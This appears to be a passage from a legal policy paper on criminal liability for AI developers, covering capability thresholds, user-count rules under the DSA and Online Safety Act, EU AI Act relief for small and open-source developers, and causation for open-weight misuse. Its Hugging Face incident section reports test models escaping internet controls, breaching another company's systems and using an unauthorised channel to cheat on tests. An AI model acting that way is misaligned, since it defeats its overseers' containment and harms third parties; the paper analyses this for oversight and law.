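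A developer can allow for noise in the scores by acting at a margin below the cut-off. If a model completes 50 of 100 tasks, the confidence interval for its true success rate is about 40% to 60%, so a developer that acts at that score can be fairly confident that the true rate has not yet passed 60%. With 400 tasks, the margin could shrink to about five percentage points. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used "alert thresholds" for a similar purpose, to flag models that might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests.

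Nobody can set the margin by arithmetic alone, because it also has to allow for weak testing and later improvements. *General capability and capabilities generally* argues that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot measure how much better one is than another. Ten points might therefore represent a small gain near the bottom of the scale and a very large one near the top. The margin also creates a new line to argue about at 50, but a mistake there matters less, because a model that scores 52 without extra safeguards is probably still below the dangerous level. A civil penalty would be enough for breaching the lower line, leaving the criminal law for developers that failed to test or ignored a notice.

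### The incentive not to test

Any law that makes a bad test result costly gives developers a reason not to test. Suppose a test costs Lab A $1 million and has a 40% chance of showing that the lab needs $10 million of safeguards. The expected cost of testing is $5 million, while not testing costs nothing unless there is a penalty. If the regulator catches half of the developers that don't test, the penalty has to exceed $10 million to make testing cheaper. California's maximum penalty of $1 million would not be enough.

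Raising the fine would bring it to half of Lab A's annual revenue, and Firm C could not pay it. The law could instead shift the burden of proof at trial. If a developer had to test and did not, the court would presume that its model was above the cut-off unless the developer proved otherwise. Under *Sheldrake*, this rule has a reasonable chance of surviving, because the developer could have obtained the evidence and chose not to. If a developer had tested properly, the burden would stay on prosecutors as usual, so a score of 64 would not be enough to convict it.

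The presumption should not apply to a developer with no reason to suspect danger. Collective D, whose 10^24-operation model is far below every leading system, could show that similar models had passed the same tests. But if a volunteer had reported that the model gave useful advice on growing a pathogen, the group would need to test or withdraw it.

Developers also need some protection for the results they collect. OpenAI voluntarily announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level, but its lawyers might have advised against the announcement if reaching that level had been an element of an offence. A statute could require developers to keep every result and send it to the regulator. It could also bar prosecutors from relying on an alarming score alone, but only if the developer had reported the score promptly and strengthened its safeguards.

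## Number of users as a threshold

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do for one person, but total harm can also depend on how many people use it. European and British laws on online services already add duties as a service's audience grows, and both now cover part of ChatGPT. However, a user threshold would leave a large gap because it would miss models without public users. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into another company's systems, and the main model involved had no public users.

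### The EU's line at 45 million

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, reserves its heaviest duties for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. They must assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections, minors, mental health and public security, among other things. They must undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data.

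The Act requires providers to count their own users and publish the monthly average over the previous six months, updating the figure at least twice a year. People are counted even if they have no account, so anyone who submits a query to a search engine and sees the results is included. Providers should count each person once where possible and may leave out bots. A service that passes the threshold has four months to comply after the Commission designates it, and it loses its designation if its number of users stays below the threshold for a year.

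The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026 and gave it until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It is the first AI chatbot to be designated under the Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*).

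ChatGPT's DSA designation depends on its ability to search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that OpenAI's figure of 159.1 million EU users covers only people who use the search function, a fraction of the chatbot's audience. Whether the duties extend to ordinary conversations is unsettled, but Vermeulen and Lemoine think they might, because OpenAI has to assess risks from "related systems" as well as from the search engine. The British regulator, Ofcom, lists ChatGPT Search in its *Register of categorised services* among search engines with more than 7 million UK users, but explicitly states that this is not a finding about the rest of the chatbot.

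If 30% of Company B's 200 million users were in the EU, it would have 60 million users there. If only two-thirds of them used its search function, 40 million would count toward the EU's threshold, and the company would fall below it. Making search the default could put the company over the threshold without making the model more dangerous.

### Counting businesses

The AI Act's user criteria cover businesses as well as individuals. Under Annex XIII, the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. This presumption alone does not oblige the Commission to designate the model.

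Counting business customers suits developers that sell to other companies. If a bank builds Lab A's model into its app, a count of Lab A's own users would miss the app's customers, because they are the bank's users. But a bakery and a hospital chain would each count as one business, as would a company that runs thousands of AI agents.

The table assumes that Lab A earns all its revenue either from individuals paying $20 a month, which would give it about 83,000 subscribers, or from businesses.

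| Line | Lab A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| DSA: 45 million monthly users in the EU | Far below | Above if at least 22.5% of its users are in the EU and use its search function |
| UK search engines: more than 7 million monthly users | Far below | Above if more than 3.5% of its users are in the UK and use its search function |
| AI Act: 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Reached if they pay an average of $2,000 a year | Probably above |

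Lab A could therefore reach the AI Act's user threshold with its present revenue, although its own user base would be less than 1/500 of the DSA's threshold.

### Size against risk in the Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 is the best test of what happens when lawmakers have to choose between size and risk. Every service within the Act has to deal with illegal content and, where relevant, protect children. Category 1 services have extra duties, such as publishing transparency reports and letting adults filter out users who have not verified their identity. Under regulations made in February 2025, a service is in Category 1 if it has either:

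- more than 34 million monthly UK users and a content recommender system, meaning an algorithm that affects which posts people see; or
- more than 7 million monthly UK users, a recommender system, and a way for users to forward or share content.

Ofcom recommended these figures, which are roughly half and a tenth of the UK population. It expected 12 to 16 services to meet them.

Parliament had wanted more flexibility. In July 2023, Woods, Perrin and Walsh warned in *Bringing small high-harm platforms into the Online Safety Bill* that the Bill did not address the risks from small, harmful platforms. The next day, the House of Lords backed an amendment by Baroness Morgan that changed "and" to "or", so that ministers could define Category 1 by a service's features alone. Its supporters were concerned about suicide forums and sites that spread racist abuse. The government accepted the amendment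 that September.

Ministers then had the power but did not use it. According to a letter from the UK government (2025), Ofcom had considered a test without user numbers and rejected it because its research showed that reach affects how content spreads. In Hansard's *Online Safety Act 2023 (Category 1, Category 2A and Category 2B Threshold Conditions) Regulations 2025* (2025), the minister, Baroness Jones, added that a test based on features might cover hundreds of small, low-risk services. She said the government had looked for a workable way to include small but risky services and had not found one.

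Morgan replied that the Act required ministers to take the spread of content into account, but not as the only consideration. This reading is convincing, but it doesn't supply the definition that ministers lacked. Lord Clement-Jones warned that harmful users would move to platforms with lighter rules. Ofcom's chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes (2024), had written that even the smallest services can pose a significant risk. But Ofcom's *FAQs* (2026) confirm that the regulator cannot put a service with too few users in Category 1, however risky the service is.

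Hansard's *Draft Online Safety Act 2023* (2025) records another minister telling a Commons committee that the baseline duties would apply to more than 100,000 services. Those duties limit the damage, since a small forum escapes only the additional layer. If a user threshold decided who could commit a failure-to-prevent offence, a small AI developer would escape altogether. Lawmakers would also have less excuse for leaving it out, because training compute and test results give them some way to identify a small but dangerous developer, whereas ministers had nothing comparable for forums.

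### The Wikimedia case

The same thresholds nearly covered Wikipedia, which hardly anyone considers dangerous. About 26 million people in the UK use it each month, and a tool that helps its volunteer moderators sort new pages might count as a recommender system. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts it, asked the High Court to declare the regulations unlawful. It said Category 1 status could force it to shut out about three-quarters of its UK readers, disable important features, or take on duties it could not manage. Filtering out unverified contributors is hard when many people have written parts of the same article.

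The foundation also argued that ministers should have considered how long people spend on a service, since users spent an average of 18 minutes a month on Wikipedia and 32 hours on the sites of Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company.

In *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), Mr Justice Johnson dismissed Wikimedia's claim. He accepted that the criteria were imperfect, but held that ministers may choose a broad rule even if it covers some harmless cases and misses some harmful ones. Nobody had proposed a fully worked-out alternative, and there was no clear evidence linking time spent on a site to how widely content spreads. He stressed that the ruling did not give ministers and Ofcom a "green light" to significantly impede Wikipedia's operations.

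Ofcom's register, published in July 2026, names 11 Category 1 services. Wikipedia appears only on a list of "emerging" services, which brings no extra duties. Its audience is well above 7 million, so its features must have kept it out of Category 1. Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation* says the case delayed the register, which had been due in summer 2025. Most of the additional duties were still under consultation, and Ofcom's *Giving users more choice, control and trust in their online experience* (2026) set a 2 October deadline for responses.

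The judge noted that fixed cut-offs are more common where officials make huge numbers of decisions, as with welfare benefits, whereas fewer than 20 services were likely to be in Category 1. He added that Parliament could have let the regulator decide case by case. There are also few developers of the most capable models, so a regulator could assess them individually.

He also explained why users are hard to count. Wikipedia's readers need not log in, one person may use several devices, bots look like people, and virtual private networks hide where a reader is. Ofcom can work with a reasonable estimate, but in a criminal trial a disputed user count would raise the same problem of proof as a disputed compute estimate.

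### What reach measures well

User numbers are a good guide to harm when each incident is small and the same fault repeats. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful medical answer once in every million conversations and each user has one conversation a day. Company B's chatbot would give 200 such answers a day, while Lab A's, with 83,000 users, would give one about every 12 days. Company B could spot the pattern within a day or two, but Lab A would need more than six years to see 200 cases. A court could therefore reasonably expect Company B to monitor its chatbot for rare faults, though the same monitoring would achieve little at Lab A.

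Persuasion works similarly. If a slant in the model's answers changed the vote of one user in 10,000, it would change 20,000 votes at Company B and about eight at Lab A. One model's bias would push everyone the same way, whereas the biases of thousands of human advisers would partly cancel out. The DSA's focus on elections, minors and mental health fits this kind of harm, and Vermeulen and Lemoine would extend its risk assessments to how ChatGPT selects and cites its sources.

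The number of users is a poorer guide to the risk of rare, deliberate attacks, because attackers would look for the model with the weakest safeguards. If one person in 10 million wanted to build a biological weapon, and such people chose models as the rest of the public does, Company B would expect to have 20 of them among its users and Lab A would almost certainly have none. But if Lab A had weaker safeguards, they might choose it instead, and one of them could be enough to carry out an attack. User numbers also exclude copies of a model that people download and run themselves.

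### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, where they obtained some private data. OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company had never intended to release.

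METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated the models' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents used an unauthorised channel to exchange information that helped them cheat on the tests, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators looked almost entirely at one week in July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, which a court would have to assess if the company relied on a procedures defence.

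OpenAI reports that it had not applied its customer protections to these tests. When it later tried the model with ChatGPT's standard setup, attempts to compromise infrastructure were more than 100 times rarer. OpenAI also found that the system it was using by late August to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems, although the company had by then used hindsight to improve its monitoring.

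Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI already monitored models' reasoning in many of its training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but not in these tests. A law that scaled duties only by number of users would give developers little reason to close such gaps.

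OpenAI has a very large public audience, so a user threshold applied to the whole company would have covered it by luck. But the DSA and the Online Safety Act apply to particular services, which do not include a research model that the public cannot use. Neither a company-wide nor a per-service user threshold would have covered Lab A if it had run the same tests.

### Internal use as deployment

One remedy is to define "deployment" to include a developer's own use of its model, as Slabe (2026) does in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*. The developer would then have to answer for serious harm from an unreleased model as it would for harm from a public one. Slabe also cites a legal analysis that found state AI laws arguably did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face incident. California's duty to summarise the risks of internal use does not apply to Lab A.

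Internal use includes safety testing, but running a test would not be a crime under a failure-to-prevent offence. Reasonable precautions during a test mostly mean keeping the model contained and being able to stop it. If the law did discourage such tests, developers would know less about their models. OpenAI, for example, relaxed its safeguards partly to find out what its models could do.

The definition could also cover a student running a small model on a laptop. A high threshold of harm would keep nearly all such cases out of court. A statute could specify in advance when developers should prepare, based on what the model can access, such as the internet, passwords or other people's computers, and how long it runs without supervision. The number of agents might also be a useful criterion, though a single agent with broad access could do more damage than a thousand without it.

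Size would still affect how a developer contains its model. After the incident, OpenAI told staff who respond to its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees. That is 7% of Lab A's staff but 0.05% of Company B's. Lab A could instead run its riskiest tests only while someone is watching, on computers with no internet connection. Testing would take longer, but a court could accept this approach as proportionate. The court should be much less willing to accept a test that Lab A left running over a weekend with nobody able to stop it.

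## Lighter duties for small firms and open-source models in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's safety requirements apply to firms of every size, so a twelve-person company that sells a high-risk system has to test it, control its risks and arrange human oversight, as a multinational does. The Act shortens the paperwork for small firms, lowers some of their fees and caps most of their fines at a smaller amount. Developers who publish their work under an open-source licence can skip some documentation, unless the model or product falls into one of the Act's riskier categories.

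*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote many of these rules. It came into force on 27 July and postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses, which were due to begin six days later.

### Who counts as small

The Act uses the EU's standard definition of an SME, which is a firm with fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of up to €50 million or assets of up to €43 million. Firm C qualifies easily. Lab A also qualifies, whatever its assets, because its revenue of about €17 million is below the turnover limit. An investor could change this, because a firm normally has to add to its own figures a share of the staff and turnover of any company that owns at least 25% of it.

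The Omnibus extended much of the relief to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the SME definition but still have fewer than 750 staff and either turnover of up to €150 million or assets of up to €129 million. Lawmakers reasoned that such companies grow faster than SMEs but have similar trouble with paperwork. Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament announces agreement on simplified rules for small mid-cap companies* (2026) describes a provisional deal that would set the limit at 1,000 staff in several other EU laws, including financial ones. An AI company with 900 staff could then count as a small mid-cap under the rules for raising money from investors but as a large company under the AI Act's documentation rules.

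### Shorter forms, same requirements

The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name, must write technical documentation showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. SMEs and mid-caps can do this on a simplified form, which the Commission has to design and outside assessors must accept. The form has to cover every topic in the full documentation, but these firms can write less about each one.

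Providers also need a quality management system, meaning written rules and responsibilities for design, testing, data and incidents. Article 17 lets them scale it to the size of their organisation, but they must always "respect the degree of rigour and the level of protection" that compliance requires. SMEs, though not mid-caps, can meet some elements in a simplified way, and the Commission will issue guidelines on how. The original Act offered this only to firms with fewer than ten staff, which excluded even Firm C. The relief still excludes any SME with a "partner" or "linked" company, which could rule out Lab A if a large company owned a quarter of it.

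Small firms also get help from public authorities. Under the European Commission's *Article 62*, SMEs based in the EU have priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test systems under official supervision before selling them. Authorities must also offer SMEs training and answer their questions. Fees for outside assessments must reflect a firm's size and market. Lower fees will mainly help makers of regulated products such as medical devices, because providers can assess most of the listed high-risk uses themselves.

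Every member state now has until 2 August 2027 to open a sandbox, a year longer than before. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may open one for the whole EU, with priority for SMEs and mid-caps. Under Article 57, a company that follows its sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith does not face administrative fines, though it must still compensate anyone it harms. Meta wanted similar protection from the Italian offence.

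### Fine caps for Firm C and Company B

The Act has three levels of fine for most breaches, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists a fixed sum and a share of worldwide turnover for each. A large company can be fined up to the higher amount, but the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* caps an SME's fine at the lower one.

At $1.15 to the euro, Firm C has a turnover of €1.74 million, Lab A €17.4 million and Company B €17.4 billion. Their maximum fines would be:

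| Breach | Fixed sum or share of turnover | Firm C | Lab A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% | €122,000 | €1.2 million | €1.2 billion |
| High-risk duties and most others | €15 million or 3% | €52,000 | €522,000 | €522 million |
| Misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €17,000 | €174,000 | €174 million |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | €15 million or 3%, always the higher | Normally not applicable | €15 million | €522 million |

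For a high-risk breach, Firm C and Company B therefore both risk a fine of up to 3% of a year's turnover. Without the SME rule, Firm C would risk €15 million, more than eight years' turnover. The rule treats the two companies much more evenly than the Italian fines, which would be a thousand times larger for Firm C than for Company B relative to turnover. But the cap covers only fines under the AI Act. The lowest fine for a company under Italy's Article 437-bis, €154,800 before any reduction, is higher than the Act's maximum for Firm C, even for a banned practice.

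The cap does not apply to model providers. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider of any size that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently can be fined up to the higher amount. Lab A could therefore be fined up to 86% of its yearly revenue, although the Commission has to keep the fine proportionate. Article 101 would not normally apply to Firm C, because its extra training is too small to make it the provider of the model it adapted.

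The Omnibus limited how much a firm's maximum fines rise when it outgrows SME status. Suppose Lab A's headcount rose to 260 and stayed there for two years, long enough to end its SME status. Under the old text, its maximum fine for a high-risk breach would have risen from €522,000 to €15 million. As a mid-cap, its maximum stays at €522,000. For banned practices, however, mid-caps face the higher amount, so that maximum would rise from €1.2 million to €35 million.

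### A safeguards test without a size exemption

The Omnibus added a ban that resembles a failure-to-prevent offence. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if it intends its system to produce such material, or if the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes.

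According to the Omnibus's preamble, safeguards should be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, allowing for foreseeable attempts to get round them. Examples include refusal training, content filters and abuse detection.

Neither the ban nor this explanation mentions the provider's size, so Firm C would have to meet the same test as Company B. Size affects only the maximum fine. Unlike section 7 of the Bribery Act, the ban can apply before anyone has caused the harm, and it does not expressly make the provider prove that its safeguards were adequate. Under the preamble, how a developer distributes its system, including by open-source release, matters only in deciding what the developer must do after people have got round the safeguards.

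### What open-source developers can skip

The Act distinguishes a model, the trained network itself, from an AI system, a product such as a chatbot that uses one. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists four exemptions:

| Article | What the developer can skip | When the exemption does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| 2(12) | The whole Act, for an AI system | The system is high-risk, falls under a ban, or has transparency duties such as telling people that they are talking to an AI |
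| 25(4) | A written agreement with companies that build its tools or components into high-risk systems | The component is a general-purpose model |
| 53(2) | Technical documentation for authorities, and information for companies that build on its model | The model has systemic risk |
| 54(6) | An authorised representative in the EU, if the developer is outside it | The model has systemic risk |

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model qualifies for the lighter open-source duties only if its licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and the developer doesn't charge for it. The developer must also publish the model's parameters (including the weights), its architecture and information about how to use it. Many open-weight models would not qualify. A licence that forbids commercial use, for example, would disqualify a model even if anyone can download it.

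The Act defines open-source systems more loosely than open-source models. Iana Kazeeva, a researcher at Austria's Software Competence Center Hagenberg, criticises Article 2(12) for exempting open-source systems without defining them precisely. This imprecision would matter more in a criminal statute, where a developer could go to prison for misreading the exemption.

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires even exempt model providers to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. These duties remain because published weights do not show what data the developer used or whether it had the right to do so.

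These duties would probably apply to Collective D's model. The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Collective D used ten times that amount. The Commission raised this threshold after a public consultation, because the smaller models among its examples came from universities and research nonprofits. It also makes exceptions for narrow models, such as one that only transcribes speech, regardless of how much compute their training used.

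The exemption from written agreements does not cover general-purpose models. If Firm C built Collective D's model into software that controls a water supply, Article 25(4), read literally, would require the two to agree in writing what information and technical help the collective would provide. Collective D might not know that Firm C exists. Because the Omnibus made breaches of this rule punishable at the 3% level, lawmakers should have extended the exemption to general-purpose models, or at least to those without systemic risk.

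### Why systemic risk ends the exemption

The EU AI Act's lighter duties for open-source models do not apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Under Recital 104, an open licence and transparency about the model are not a sufficient reason to excuse its provider from the Act's obligations.

The exemption covers the two documentation duties because they exist to inform authorities and other developers about a model, and publishing the model provides much of that information. Publishing it does not replace the extra duties on models with systemic risk, such as evaluation and incident reporting, and it makes some of the risks harder to control. If the model that Firm C adapted, which was trained with 2×10^25 operations, were fully open-source, its original developer would still have both the documentation duties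 and the extra duties.

### Smaller signatories to the Code of Practice

Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments published in July 2025. A provider that does not sign has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate, which may be harder for a small firm without specialist lawyers.

Article 56 of the Act requires reporting commitments in codes of practice to reflect differences in the participants' size and capacity. The Code's safety and security chapter, which concerns models with systemic risk, therefore lets SMEs and mid-caps comply in simplified ways, for example by reporting less. Lab A could benefit from this even though its model was trained with 2×10^26 operations, twenty times the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Less frequent reporting to the AI Office would be a sensible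 concession if Lab A still ran the same tests and the AI Office still learned of dangerous results in time to act.

The Omnibus's preamble states that codes of practice have limited legal effect and, unlike harmonised European standards, do not give providers who follow them a presumption of compliance. However, the Commission must consider a provider's commitments under a code when it sets a fine.

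### Have small firms benefited?

It is too early to measure the effect of most of these provisions, because the high-risk duties they simplify have not started. The duties for listed uses now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028. The European Union admits in the Omnibus's preamble that late standards and national preparations made compliance more burdensome than expected.

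The delay is the main benefit so far, but it helps Company B as much as Firm C. It also favours firms already in the market. If a company sells the first unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling that type without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. A start-up that launches a rival product in 2028 must comply from the first day.

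The Commission has until 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties start, to publish a template for monitoring systems after sale. Large companies can pay advisers to prepare their own version, while small firms are more likely to wait for the template.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), a legal commentary on the Omnibus, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels has mostly bought itself time. This is fair about the delay but too harsh about the fines, since a firm that outgrows SME status can avoid a 29-fold increase in its maximum fine for a high-risk breach. A change that lawmakers made for everybody may be more useful to small firms. Providers and users of AI previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now only have to take measures to support it. The preamble cites data showing that the stricter duty burdened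 smaller firms in particular.

### What a criminal statute could copy

A standard form is the easiest provision to copy, because a regulator designs it once and every small developer can use it to record risks, tests and decisions. Skansen had few records to show the jury, and a form would have set out which ones to keep. The statute should treat a completed form as evidence of the developer's procedures but should not presume that they were adequate.

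Article 17's combination of proportionate procedures and a fixed level of protection would also be easy to adopt. The Bribery Act guidance includes a similar point about robust outcomes, but only as advice. If the rule were in a statute, a court could accept a shorter policy from Lab A than from Company B, but not a weaker test for weapons-related abilities.

The SME fine cap would be a bad template for penalties for serious harm. A maximum fine of €522,000 ($600,000) would, by itself, give Lab A little reason to pay for a $10 million safeguard. The €15 million maximum for model providers (about $17 million) is a better deterrent. A sandbox could reassure careful developers, but it needs officials who understand the models, and a small regulator could supervise only a few at a time.

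A broader objection is that neither a licence nor a headcount measures how dangerous a model is. A licence sets what people may do with a model but doesn't limit the model's capabilities. A criminal offence that fully exempted SMEs and open-source developers would not cover Lab A and might not cover some of the riskiest open-source releases.

The Act largely avoids this problem because its exemptions do not remove any duty to test a model for dangerous abilities. Only providers of models with systemic risk have that duty, and they cannot use the open-source exemption or claim to be too small. Similarly, the Act still covers an open-source system if it is high-risk or falls under a ban. A criminal statute could follow the same rule, reducing paperwork for small or open-source developers without reducing their duty to find out whether a model is dangerous.

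That answer depends on how well the Act defines systemic risk. A model that learned from a much stronger one might need only 9×10^24 training operations, which is below the threshold for presuming systemic risk. The Commission could still designate it, but if the developer had already published the weights, nobody could recall the copies. The statute should therefore require any developer relying on the open-source exemption to make a short danger assessment before release, and withdraw the exemption if the assessment reveals a serious risk or the developer never made one.

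## Open-weight releases and harm by downstream users

If a stranger downloads an open-weight model and commits a serious crime with it, an offence copied from section 7 of the Bribery Act would almost certainly not make the developer liable. An offence based on the harm itself might, but only if the legislature settles difficult questions about causation.

### Why a downloader is not an associated person

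Under section 8 of the *Bribery Act 2010*, a downloader would be an associated person only if they performed services for the developer or on its behalf. The *Bribery Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* (2010) add that the test depends on what the person was doing at the time, not on their general position. Ministers meant the test to be broad, but the law firm Willkie explains that a supplier meets it by performing services, not simply by selling goods.

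Someone who downloads a model has a weaker connection to its developer than a supplier does. Suppose Lab A published its weights and a stranger used them to break into a hospital's network. The stranger would have done no work for Lab A, even if he had accepted a licence, since a licence permits him to use the model for his own purposes. Section 7 also requires an intention to win business or an advantage for the organisation, which the stranger would not have had.

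Some people downstream could still count. A contractor whom Lab A pays to adapt the model performs a service for the lab, and so might a cloud company that Lab A pays to run the model for its customers. But if the contractor used a private copy to attack a hospital, he would no longer be doing Lab A's work, so the test would probably exclude him.

Parliament could add users to the definition of an associated person. Company B would then have 200 million associated persons, and the government's advice to check the people who act for an organisation would make little sense. Parliament would also have to drop the requirement of an intention to benefit the organisation, because people who attack hospitals rarely intend to benefit an AI company. The offence would then be failing to prevent harm by anybody, and it would be clearer to draft it that way from the start.

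### An offence based on harm

Slabe's proposed offence covers public release as well as internal use. A developer would have a defence if it took reasonable precautions against the system "causing or materially assisting or encouraging such harm".

His wording is inconsistent about whether the AI must cause the harm or need only contribute to it, which matters a great deal for open weights. The defence mentions assistance, but the offence itself mentions only conduct by the AI that caused harm, and he later writes that the state must prove the system caused the harm or materially contributed to it. If an AI agent breaks into a server by itself, the version a court applies makes little difference. If a stranger asks a model for advice and then carries out the attack himself, the wording could decide the case. A legislature that wants to cover such advice should put "materially contributed"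 into the elements of the offence.

If a downstream user modified an open-weight model before causing harm with it, a court would have to decide whether it was still the original developer's system. If a little extra training made it a new system, the developer could escape almost every prosecution. But if it remained the developer's system after any amount of modification, the developer would be liable for capabilities that someone else had added. It would be fairer to ask whether the capability used to cause the harm came from the original model, and to deal with the modifier's own duties separately.

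### The stranger's own crime

Criminal courts are reluctant to hold one person responsible for what another adult freely chooses to do. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the defendant prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to a man who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction because the man had made a free and informed choice. A developer could argue that publishing weights is further from the harm than handing over a syringe.

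Causation works differently for some offences. Empress Car Company kept a diesel tank with no lock on its tap in a yard that drained into a river. An unknown person opened the tap and the diesel ran into the river. In 1998 the House of Lords upheld the company's conviction for causing the pollution. The Lords asked whether the stranger's act was a normal fact of life or something extraordinary, and held that vandalism was normal but a terrorist attack would not be.

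Under the *Empress* test, the developer of an open-weight model could, strangely, be liable for a hacking attack but not for a worse biological attack. Criminals already use software to break into computers, so a court could easily call hacking with a downloaded model a normal fact of life. A biological attack is so rare that a court might call it extraordinary, which would clear the developer. In *Kennedy*, the Lords also said that *Empress* had not laid down a general rule. An AI statute should therefore state that another person's deliberate crime does not by itself break the chain of causation, provided the developer could have foreseen that kind of misuse.

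Meta objected to this kind of reasoning in its submission to the Italian Parliament. It argued that the draft decree confused the danger from a system's design with the danger from a user's deliberate decision to do harm with it, and that criminal law must attribute the harm to the person who caused it. A failure-to-prevent offence partly meets this objection, because the developer is convicted of its own carelessness and the attacker remains responsible for the attack. But prosecutors still have to connect the carelessness to the harm.

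Prosecutors would find this hard if they had to prove that the attack would have failed without the model. Suppose an attacker had a 2% chance of success on his own and a 10% chance with the model's help. If he succeeds, the probability that the help made the difference is (10 − 2) ÷ 10, or 80%. Although the model made him five times as likely to succeed, there is still a 20% chance that he would have succeeded without it, which is too much doubt for a criminal conviction. "Materially contributed" is easier to prove because prosecutors need to show only that he used the help and that it was more than trivial.

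Even this requires evidence of the model's output to the attacker. Company B stores its users' conversations on its own servers, and the police can request them. A downloaded model runs on the attacker's computer, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that developers can neither observe nor trace how people use such models. Unless the police seize the attacker's computer with its records intact, they may not be able to prove which model he used.

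### Help that is "not otherwise publicly available"

The FRONTIER Act addresses causation in its definition of catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the definition covers a model that materially contributes to mass casualties or $1 billion of damage by giving "assistance not otherwise publicly available" in developing or releasing certain weapons, including cyber weapons. The definition excludes publicly accessible information. The bill uses it for civil duties, but an offence could use the same definition.

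The exclusion is sensible, since it would be harsh to convict a developer because its model repeated what was in a library book. But a model that put the facts in order and corrected an attacker's mistakes gave him help that no book could, even if every fact he needed was in print. A court should ask whether that help, rather than each fact, was available elsewhere.

The wording becomes awkward to apply when several developers publish similar models. If one has already released a model that gives a certain kind of help, the next can argue that the same help was otherwise publicly available. Only the first developer to release would then risk prosecution. A court could limit this by comparing in detail the help each model gives. The Chinese developer Moonshot reported that its Kimi K3.1 Pro model solved 81% of the tasks in a hacking test and that a rival open model from DeepSeek solved 85.7%.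 Both models must have solved at least 66.7% of the tasks, but K3.1 Pro could have solved up to 14.3% that the DeepSeek model did not, so a model with a lower score may still add something new.

A court should judge the developer's precautions by what else was available on the day of release, when the developer made its decision, and judge the model's contribution to the harm by what else was available on the day of the attack. A model published in 2026 might help an attacker in 2029, when dozens of others could do the same. If the court looked only at 2029, the developer would benefit from its competitors' later releases, but if it looked only at 2026, it might convict the developer over help that had since become commonplace.

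### What a developer can do before release

A procedures defence is worth something only if useful procedures exist. With open weights, nearly all of them have to come before publication.

| Procedure | Model on the developer's own servers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Before and after release | Afterwards, a bad result can only prompt a warning |
| Filtering the training data | Possible | Possible |
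| Staged access | Possible | Possible until publication |
| Screening requests and answers | Possible | Only on services that the developer runs |
| Labelling AI-generated content | Possible | Users can leave out or remove the labels |
| Banning a user | Possible | Impossible |
| Correcting a fault | For everyone at once | Only for people who install the new version |
| Withdrawing the model | Possible | Impossible for copies already downloaded |

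A developer has to test an open-weight model more thoroughly than a hosted one, because users can remove or weaken the safeguards in published weights. It therefore learns little about the risk by checking that the model refuses dangerous requests. It needs to know what the model can do after someone has removed the refusals and trained it further on a dangerous subject. Lab A could make those changes to a private copy and run its capability evaluations on that copy. A court could reasonably expect this of any developer whose model was near a dangerous level of capability, whatever the developer's headcount.

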